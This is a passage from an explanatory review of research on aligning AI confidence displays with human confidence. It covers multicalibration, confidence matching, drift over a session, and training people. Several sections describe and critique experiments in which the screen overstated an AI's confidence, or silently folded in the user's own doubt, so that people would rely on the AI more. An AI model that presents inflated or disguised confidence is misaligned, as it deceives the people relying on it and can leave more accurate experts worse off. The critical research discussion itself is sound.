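If the levels were equally common, the formula for n would guarantee a tolerance of only about 0.21 with this much data, which is no better than the alignment error the group started with. The actual result was better, probably in part because of the true fractions:

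| Measure | Towards group | Fourth group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum alignment error (MAE) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Expected alignment error (EAE) | 0.00693 | 0.00236 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The EAE fell by about two-thirds. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's preprint and the journal version report the same numbers, but both understate the drop as a reduction "by a third". The ECE hardly changed, as expected, because the AI was already calibrated on average.

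Part of the fall in alignment error may come from using fewer cells. The adjusted AI has five confidence values at each level of human confidence, which makes 20 cells instead of 48, and coarser cells tend to show fewer violations. The comparison is still strong evidence that alignment improved, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

Participants' decisions improved only slightly. After a wrong first guess, they ended on the right colour about 2 percentage points more often than the towards group. The evidence for this difference was weak, with an evidence ratio of 2.59, or a 72% probability that the rate was higher. After a right first guess, they also did about 2 points better, and the evidence was much stronger, with a ratio above 100. Overall, they made one more right guess in every 50 rounds, or about half a right guess more per game.

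This is a cleaner comparison than those between the first three groups, because the visible cards were the same. First guesses won almost equally often, 66.2% of the time in the towards group and 65.8% in the fourth group. The researchers excluded 17% of people from the towards group and 9% from the fourth group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment removed about four-fifths of the difference in MAE between the towards and away groups and almost three-quarters of the difference in EAE. If alignment error alone explained why the away group corrected more wrong guesses, the adjustment should have produced much of that 16-point advantage, but it produced about 2 points. Although benefits need not be proportional to alignment error, this suggests that most of the advantage came from the other effects of the cards.

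Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer bins or more calibration data. But this game left little room for one, because even before the adjustment, the best monotone policy was almost as good as the best policy overall.

### Displaying more confidence than the AI has

In their 2022 paper on uncalibrated models, Vodrahalli and colleagues first studied how people react to AI advice. They used the painting, city, sarcasm and income tasks, with 49 to 79 participants per task. Participants changed their answer or confidence only about half the time after seeing the AI's advice.

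The researchers therefore modelled people's reactions in two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would respond to the advice, and another predicted how far they would move if they did. Both used the person's first answer, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI agreed, and details such as age and education. For people not in the training data, the first network had an AUC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

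They then looked for the display that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If c is the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends, the displayed confidence d satisfies

$$\ln\frac{d}{1-d} = s\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + m$$

The researchers chose s and m, neither of which can be negative. If s is 1 and m is 0, the screen shows the AI's confidence unchanged. If both are 1, the screen shows 80% when the AI's confidence is 60%, and 96% when it is 90%, and never shows less than 73%. The best display had a large m, so it showed fairly high confidence even for recommendations in which the AI had low confidence.

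This adjustment is the same for everyone, and once the researchers have fitted the model, people don't have to state their confidence first. But it keeps the AI's confidence values in the same order, so unlike multicalibration, it can't remove an alignment violation.

The simulation predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this prediction with 50 new participants per task in the United States, who saw either the original or the adjusted advice. The adjusted advice improved accuracy in nearly every task. With another 50 people per task in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries combined, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

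The likely explanation is that people followed the AI more, and the AI was better than they were. When two people, or a person and an AI, disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If a more confident display makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share k of their disagreements, whichever of them is right, their accuracy changes by

$$k \times (\text{AI accuracy} - \text{human accuracy})$$

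On paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%. If people switched to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of disagreements, their accuracy would rise by 2.6 percentage points. On incomes, where the figures were 78% and 70%, it would rise by only 0.8 points. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the tasks where the AI was more accurate. An expert who is more accurate than the AI would become less accurate with the same display.

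A further test on paintings, with 100 people, supports this explanation. Some participants saw the same very high confidence for every recommendation, so they couldn't tell when the AI was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 29.1 points after the advice, compared with 28.5 for the tuned display and 19.0 for the original one, after adjusting for people's first answers. The tuned display therefore had no visible advantage in accuracy over constant high confidence, though each group had only 23 to 28 people.

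### Later evidence on overconfident displays

Later experiments have not shown that overconfidence helps in general. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an overconfident AI reduced the accuracy people gained from its help (estimated total effect −4.68, p = 0.005). In the statistical model, this reduction came through misuse, or relying on the AI when it is wrong. An underconfident AI also reduced the gain, through disuse, or ignoring the AI when it is right.

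These results don't necessarily contradict the 2022 ones. In both, overconfidence makes people rely on the AI more. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person and whether people rely on it in the right cases. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from seeing confidence scores, whether or not the scores were calibrated.

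Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no feedback on whether the AI's answers were right, so they couldn't discover that it was overconfident. People who use a system for months might discover this. If they learned that answers shown with 80% confidence were right only 60% of the time, they would probably discount the figure, and the advantage could disappear. The researchers say that their model ignores such learning and that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

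### Does the adjusted figure still describe the AI honestly?

The 2022 display gives people a false impression of the AI. In the illustration above, only about 60% of the patients shown at 80% would benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, but they suggest thinking of the change as a nudge that helps people take in a number they would otherwise underuse. The nudge may work only if people don't know about it.

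A multicalibrated figure passes the same test. Of all the patients given a figure of 60%, about 60% benefit, and the same is true among the doubtful doctor's patients alone. The figure is a more accurate estimate of the patient's chance of benefiting than the classifier's own.

The adjusted figure can still mislead people about where it comes from. In the card game, the screen labelled it "The AI's estimated likelihood", and the instructions were the same as in the other groups, so participants had no way to know that the figure depended on their own answer. In the hospital example, a doubtful doctor who sees 60% would naturally think that the AI's assessment of the patient favoured treatment. But the classifier's output was 40%, and the other 20 percentage points were added because the doctor was doubtful. The doctor might take the figure for an independent second opinion and average it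 with their own, which would count their doubts twice.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, which studied displays meant to teach, argues that the model's calibrated probability should stay available and that any change to it should be explicit. A hospital could do this by labelling both figures: "Classifier alone: 40%. Of 100 past patients with this score whose doctors were doubtful, 60 benefited." The doctor could then see that the second figure already includes their own judgment and is based on 100 cases. Neither the card game nor the 2022 experiments tested whether people decide as well when they know about the adjustment as when they don't.

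## What happens when the AI's confidence changes the person's own?

Adjusting an AI's displayed confidence to fit a person works only while the person's own confidence stays the same. But people who work together come to report similar confidence, and a person who works with an AI may likewise come to report confidence similar to the AI's.

### Pairs of people

Psychologists call this confidence matching. *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* (Bang, 2015) compared people doing a visual task with a partner and alone. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for pairs. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, the computer showed both to the partner, and the more confident answer became the joint decision. Partners' confidence was more similar than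 that of people working alone, especially when they learned whether they had been right.

The rule gives partners a reason to match their average confidence. If one person habitually says 90% and the other 70%, the first person wins nearly every disagreement, whoever is right. Once both average 80%, the more confident answer on a given trial is more likely to be the one based on better evidence. Matching works well for partners of similar ability, but if one is much better at the task, it hides that difference in ability.

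People also match each other's confidence when they don't make decisions jointly. In *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) had people work alone, then see a partner's answers and confidence, then work alone again. The partners' average confidence converged.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish this overall convergence from what happens on a single question. In their experiment, 105 pairs answered general-knowledge questions, and partners' confidence quickly became more similar once they had seen each other's answers or talked them over. With an AI, that kind of change is ordinary advice-taking, as when a doctor raises an estimate from 60% to 70% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80%. Overall convergence affects H itself, because the doctor starts making different estimates for later patients before seeing the AI's.

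### Three stages of guessing incomes

Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence converged overall with an AI's. Their 270 participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 alone again. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 questions in the middle stage, and its average confidence was 80.40%.

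The main analysis used only the ratings that participants gave before seeing the AI's answer. There were six groups of 45 people, and three of the groups learned after each question whether they had been right. The AI's role also varied. It advised a person who made the final decision, acted as an equal partner under the rule that the more confident answer won, or made the decision while the person only watched.

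The researchers calculated the gap between each person's average confidence in each stage and 80.40%. The gap narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and was still 0.30 standard deviations below its original level after the AI was removed. Among people with an AI adviser, the gap had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points in the middle stage, so the initial narrowing was probably only two or three points.

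The AI's role made no detectable difference, but feedback did. Without feedback, the gap narrowed by 0.53 standard deviations and stayed 0.41 below its starting level. With feedback, it narrowed by 0.32 and stayed 0.18 below its starting level, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues think feedback draws people's confidence towards their own accuracy, which was about 64%, well below the AI's confidence. If so, feedback would not limit the narrowing for someone who was right 80% of the time, because their accuracy and the AI's confidence would both move their confidence in the same direction.

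### Who gains from moving towards the AI

Whether convergence improves calibration depends on how a person's confidence compares with their accuracy and with the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues sort people into four types. The table gives the number of participants of each type in the middle stage and an invented example in which the person's confidence moves halfway to an AI confidence of 80%.

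| Type | Participants | Example's accuracy | Example's confidence | Distance from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overconfident, surer than the AI | 25 | 64% | 90% to 85% | 26 to 21 points |
| B: overconfident, less sure than the AI | 201 | 64% | 72% to 76% | 8 to 12 points |
| C: underconfident, surer than the AI | 0 | 90% | 86% to 83% | 4 to 7 points |
| D: underconfident, less sure than the AI | 44 | 68% | 60% to 70% | 8 to 2 points |

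Convergence helps type A and harms types B and C. It helps type D at first, but the person in the example would be 12 points overconfident if their confidence reached 80%. About three-quarters of the participants were type B. Nobody was type C, which would require being right more than 80% of the time. With a less accurate and less confident AI, more people would be type A or type C.

It is less clear that convergence damaged anyone's calibration. With accuracy held constant, type B participants had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) the closer their confidence was to the AI's (r = −0.80 between ECE and the gap), while type A participants had a lower one (r = 0.99). But these correlations follow almost automatically from how ECE is calculated. If someone is overconfident at every confidence level, their ECE is their average confidence minus their accuracy. Among such people who are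 equally accurate and more confident than the AI, those further from the AI's confidence must therefore have a higher ECE, whether or not the AI influenced them.

The correlation between people's accuracy and confidence also fell, from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.03 in the last. That drop is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the stages as independent, so it could be due to chance.

Participants with a higher ECE also tended to make less accurate final decisions with the AI, with a correlation of −0.22 for an AI adviser and −0.43 for an AI partner. But lower ability could explain both, because being wrong more often raises an overconfident person's ECE and also tends to make final decisions less accurate. A more direct test would measure how each person's ECE changed after the AI was introduced and compare that with the change among people who never used one.

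### Did the AI cause the narrowing?

Most participants began less confident than the AI, so anything that made people more confident in general, such as practice, would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's average came down while others who started below it went up, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Someone whose confidence is unusually high in one stage will usually be closer to their normal level in the next.

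Regression to the mean can't explain why the average gap shrank. Suppose one person goes from 85% to 65% and another goes from 65% to 85%. Both changes fit regression to the mean, but the pair's average distance from 80% is 10 points both times. The average gap shrinks only if the group shifts or bunches together.

The AI's confidence may not have caused this change, because every participant used an AI and its average confidence was always the same. A group that answered all 120 questions alone would have shown how much confidence changes with practice. A second AI with a different average confidence, such as 65%, would have shown whether people move towards whatever confidence they see. Each stage also had different questions, and the researchers did not control their difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed between stages, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but questions can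 seem easier even when people don't get more of them right.

Without a comparison group that receives no AI advice, a fall in people's confidence can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. In another experiment, reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned four events and rated their confidence in advance. Everyone planned the first and last without advice, and some received AI advice on the two in between. People's confidence in themselves fell from the first event to the last by about the same amount whether or not they had received advice.

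This result doesn't rule out convergence. Participants received advice only twice, and the analysis tested whether average confidence changed. If some people raise their confidence towards the AI's and others lower theirs, the average can stay the same.

In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2025), participants made visual judgments, such as which of two boxes held more dots, alongside one partner and then another. They believed the partners were earlier participants, but a computer generated both. Each partner was right about 80% of the time, but one was about 67% confident on average and the other about 92%.

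The same people gave higher confidence ratings with the more confident partner, by 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points across two experiments with 29 and 59 participants. That is 18% to 30% of the 25-point difference between the partners. The researchers randomised the order of the partners, so practice can't explain the result. This is stronger evidence than the income study provides that a partner's confidence changes people's first ratings, although these participants thought their partners were human. The comparison doesn't show whether the confident partner raised people's ratings, the cautious one lowered them, or both.

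### Feeling surer or only saying so

People might change the confidence they report without feeling any more or less sure. To test this, Friedemann and colleagues sometimes offered a second, easier look at the problem instead of showing the partner's answer. People who feel sure of their answer should be more likely to decline the second look.

In one version of the task, the more confident answer became the joint decision and participants learned whether it was right. Their confidence ratings shifted by about 7.5 points between partners, but their requests for a second look did not shift to match. At the same stated confidence, they declined a second look more often with the cautious partner than with the confident one, which suggests they felt surer than they said when working with the cautious partner. They had a good reason to adjust their ratings, because otherwise one partner's answers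 would have dominated the joint decisions.

In the other version, which had no joint decision and no feedback, people tended to ask for a second look more often with the cautious partner. This could mean they actually felt less sure, but the evidence is weak because the tendency was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10).

In the income study, participants with an AI partner also had a reason to exaggerate their confidence, since higher confidence made their own answer more likely to be chosen over the AI's. Participants who only watched the AI had no such reason, yet the researchers found no difference between the roles. Strategic reporting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

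The distinction matters because a doctor who really feels surer may skip a useful test. If the doctor only reports higher numbers, they will order the same tests as before, but a stated 70% will reflect weaker evidence than it used to.

### A cautious display that improved calibration

An AI's influence on people's confidence can also be useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts. They judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each one, then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they took a test without correct answers or AI predictions.

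Three groups of 100 people saw predictions from the same underconfident neural network, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. Calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group, close to the display's own 0.036, and hardly changed in the other two. Better classification and practice can't explain the difference, because accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups and every group had the same amount of practice. These comparisons make the experiment more convincing than the income study, although it covered only one session and tested only novices.

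Participants' answers changed surprisingly little after they saw the recalibrated display. If people always moved towards an AI's level of certainty, the answers should have become more extreme, because participants initially gave such extreme probabilities in almost half of their answers and the display gave them much more often. Blanchard and colleagues cite the opposite pattern in human pairs, where the less confident partner usually gains more confidence than the other loses. The difference may be because the novices had already seen 100 of their answers marked and knew that being certain and wrong would sharply reduce their chance of a $4 bonus.

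### Why this looks like a general shift

People can make their confidence less extreme by lowering it in every case or by learning which cases are hard. Suppose a novice gives each of 20 cells a 90% chance of being a blast, and 14 of them are blasts. The table shows both ways the novice could improve.

| What the novice learns | New answers | Blasts |
|---|---|---|
| To be less certain in general | 75% for all 20 cells | 14 of 20 |
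| Which cells are hard | 90% for 10 cells, 50% for the other 10 | 9 of 10, and 5 of 10 |

Both reduce the calibration error, but only the second tells a doctor which cells need another look.

The blood-cell participants seem to have learned only to be less certain in general. One sign is that their resolution rose by 0.010 in the group with the cautious display, which was not reliably more than in the other groups. Resolution is a measure of discrimination that runs from 0 to 0.25 in this task and is higher when blasts are much more frequent at some stated probabilities than at others.

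The researchers also modelled how a stated probability x relates to p, the actual frequency of blasts at that probability:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + \beta$$

If α is below 1, people's answers are too extreme. With the cautious display, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore β, which was small, cells rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time at first and about 77% later. The participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

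An exploratory analysis used the model to convert each person's answers into the frequencies they stood for. This cancels a general shift. In the example, the old answer of 90% and the new answer of 75% both become 70%. If the novice had learned which cells were hard, the converted answers would spread out to 90% and 50%. The participants' converted answers spread out only slightly, and no more in the two groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw none. The researchers judged this from graphs and did not test it statistically, but the pattern agrees with the results for resolution.

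### Learning to read the AI's confidence differently

People can also change how they interpret the AI's confidence without changing their own. Participants in *Learning to Trust* judged whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and learned the truth after each judgment. The AI was right half the time in every group. A person who knew how each AI's confidence related to its accuracy would do best by believing the standard AI when its confidence was above 50%, the overconfident one above 75% and the underconfident one above 25%. The reversed AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

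| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. People had much more difficulty with the reversed AI. In that group, 44% of participants were right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

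To explain the difference, the researchers used a learning model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the participant thinks it is right, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus v. The change in w is also multiplied by ln(c/(1 − c)).

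Participants with the reversed AI started at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.59, so v is about 0.80 when the AI's confidence is 80%. Those who eventually learned the pattern had a learning rate for w of about 0.50 after the AI made an error at this confidence, so one such error would lower w by 0.56, almost to zero. Those who didn't learn had a rate of about 0.015, so the same error would lower w by only 0.02. The non-learners ended with w near zero, which means they largely ignored the AI's confidence instead of reversing it.

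The task made learning easier and faster than it would be in most real work, because feedback was immediate and someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

### Drift within a session

Asking for the person's confidence (H) before showing the AI's (A) doesn't remove the influence of the AI's earlier answers. By the tenth round of the card game, a participant had already seen at least nine AI figures. The same problem affects both datasets reused in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. The tests in that paper put the answers in random order, which spreads any drift evenly over the sequence, so they don't reveal it.

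A person's confidence would drift somewhat even without an AI. Bang devotes a chapter to how earlier trials influence confidence reports. A difference in confidence between early and late rounds is therefore not enough to show that the AI caused it.

If people's confidence moves towards the AI's during a session, the average confidence gap will be smaller in a long session than in a short one, even with the same people and the same AI.

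The effect on alignment error is less predictable. For example, the AI's confidence might be the same for two groups of patients. Those with weak signs benefit 55% of the time, and those with strong signs 75%. In the first half of a study, a doctor estimates their chances of benefiting at 60% and 70%.

- If the estimates rise by 10 points in the second half, to 70% and 80%, the patients at 70% are a mixture, and 65% of them benefit. The benefit rates are then 55%, 65% and 75%, with no violation, but the middle level mixes two kinds of patient.
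- If the estimates rise by 20 points, to 80% and 90%, the benefit rate drops from 75% among patients at 70% to 55% among those at 80%. Drift alone has created a violation of 20 points, although the doctor ranked the patients correctly in each half.

The shifts in these experiments were usually smaller, between about two and eight points, so they would mostly move answers between neighbouring cells. The card game's bins were about 25 points wide. If a participant's answers were spread evenly and the participant became six points surer, about a quarter of the answers in the two middle bins would move to the outer ones.

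Random assignment doesn't fully solve this problem, because participants' confidence may shift differently in each group. In three of the card game's groups, the AI's average confidence in the colour it favoured was about 73%. Participants who saw very one-sided cards probably began surer than that, while those who saw more evenly mixed cards may have begun less sure. The AI could therefore have lowered confidence in one group and raised it in another.

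Researchers could avoid the AI's influence on H by collecting first judgments on every case before showing any AI figures, then going through the cases again with the AI. This takes longer, and people may forget why they gave their first answers. Adding a group that never sees the AI would show how much confidence drifts without it.

### Feedback, displays and training

Feedback is the simplest way to limit an AI's influence when outcomes are known quickly. In the income study, the narrowing that remained after the AI was removed was less than half as large with feedback. In Friedemann and colleagues' first experiment, people who did the task with feedback first were less affected by a partner's confidence when they later did it without feedback. The order made no difference in the second experiment, where the two sessions used different tasks. Feedback on one task may therefore not reduce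 a partner's influence on another.

Feedback is less effective at correcting people's existing overconfidence. Participants in the blood-cell study learned the correct answers for 100 cells, but the two groups without the cautious display were as badly calibrated in the final test as during that training. Feedback is also often unavailable, as it is for untreated patients.

Changing the display takes little effort and doesn't require outcomes to be known during use, but the display has to suit the person. A cautious display helped overconfident novices, but it might make an underconfident expert's calibration worse. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people an AI with lower confidence.

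A confidence display that helps people learn may not help them decide. In their 2022 experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people's final answers improved when the screen overstated the AI's confidence. A hospital might therefore use a cautious display for practice cases and a calibrated one for real patients. A cautious display might also stop teaching caution once people learn how accurate the AI is, because they may start to read a cautious figure as a confident one. The participants in *Learning to Trust* quickly learned that an underconfident AI was right more often than its displayed confidence suggested.

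Training people is slower and more expensive than showing them an AI's probabilities, but instruction can address the particular cases a person misjudges. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, most training programmes combine expert instruction with personal feedback, and measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers. The researchers suggest that an AI that adapts its teaching to a learner's mistakes might teach people which cells are hard to judge, which they did not learn from seeing its probabilities.

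Improving alignment from the human side would also require that kind of learning. Making people more or less certain in general can correct their calibration, but it doesn't change how they rank the cases. To remove a violation, they would have to learn to rank the cases differently.
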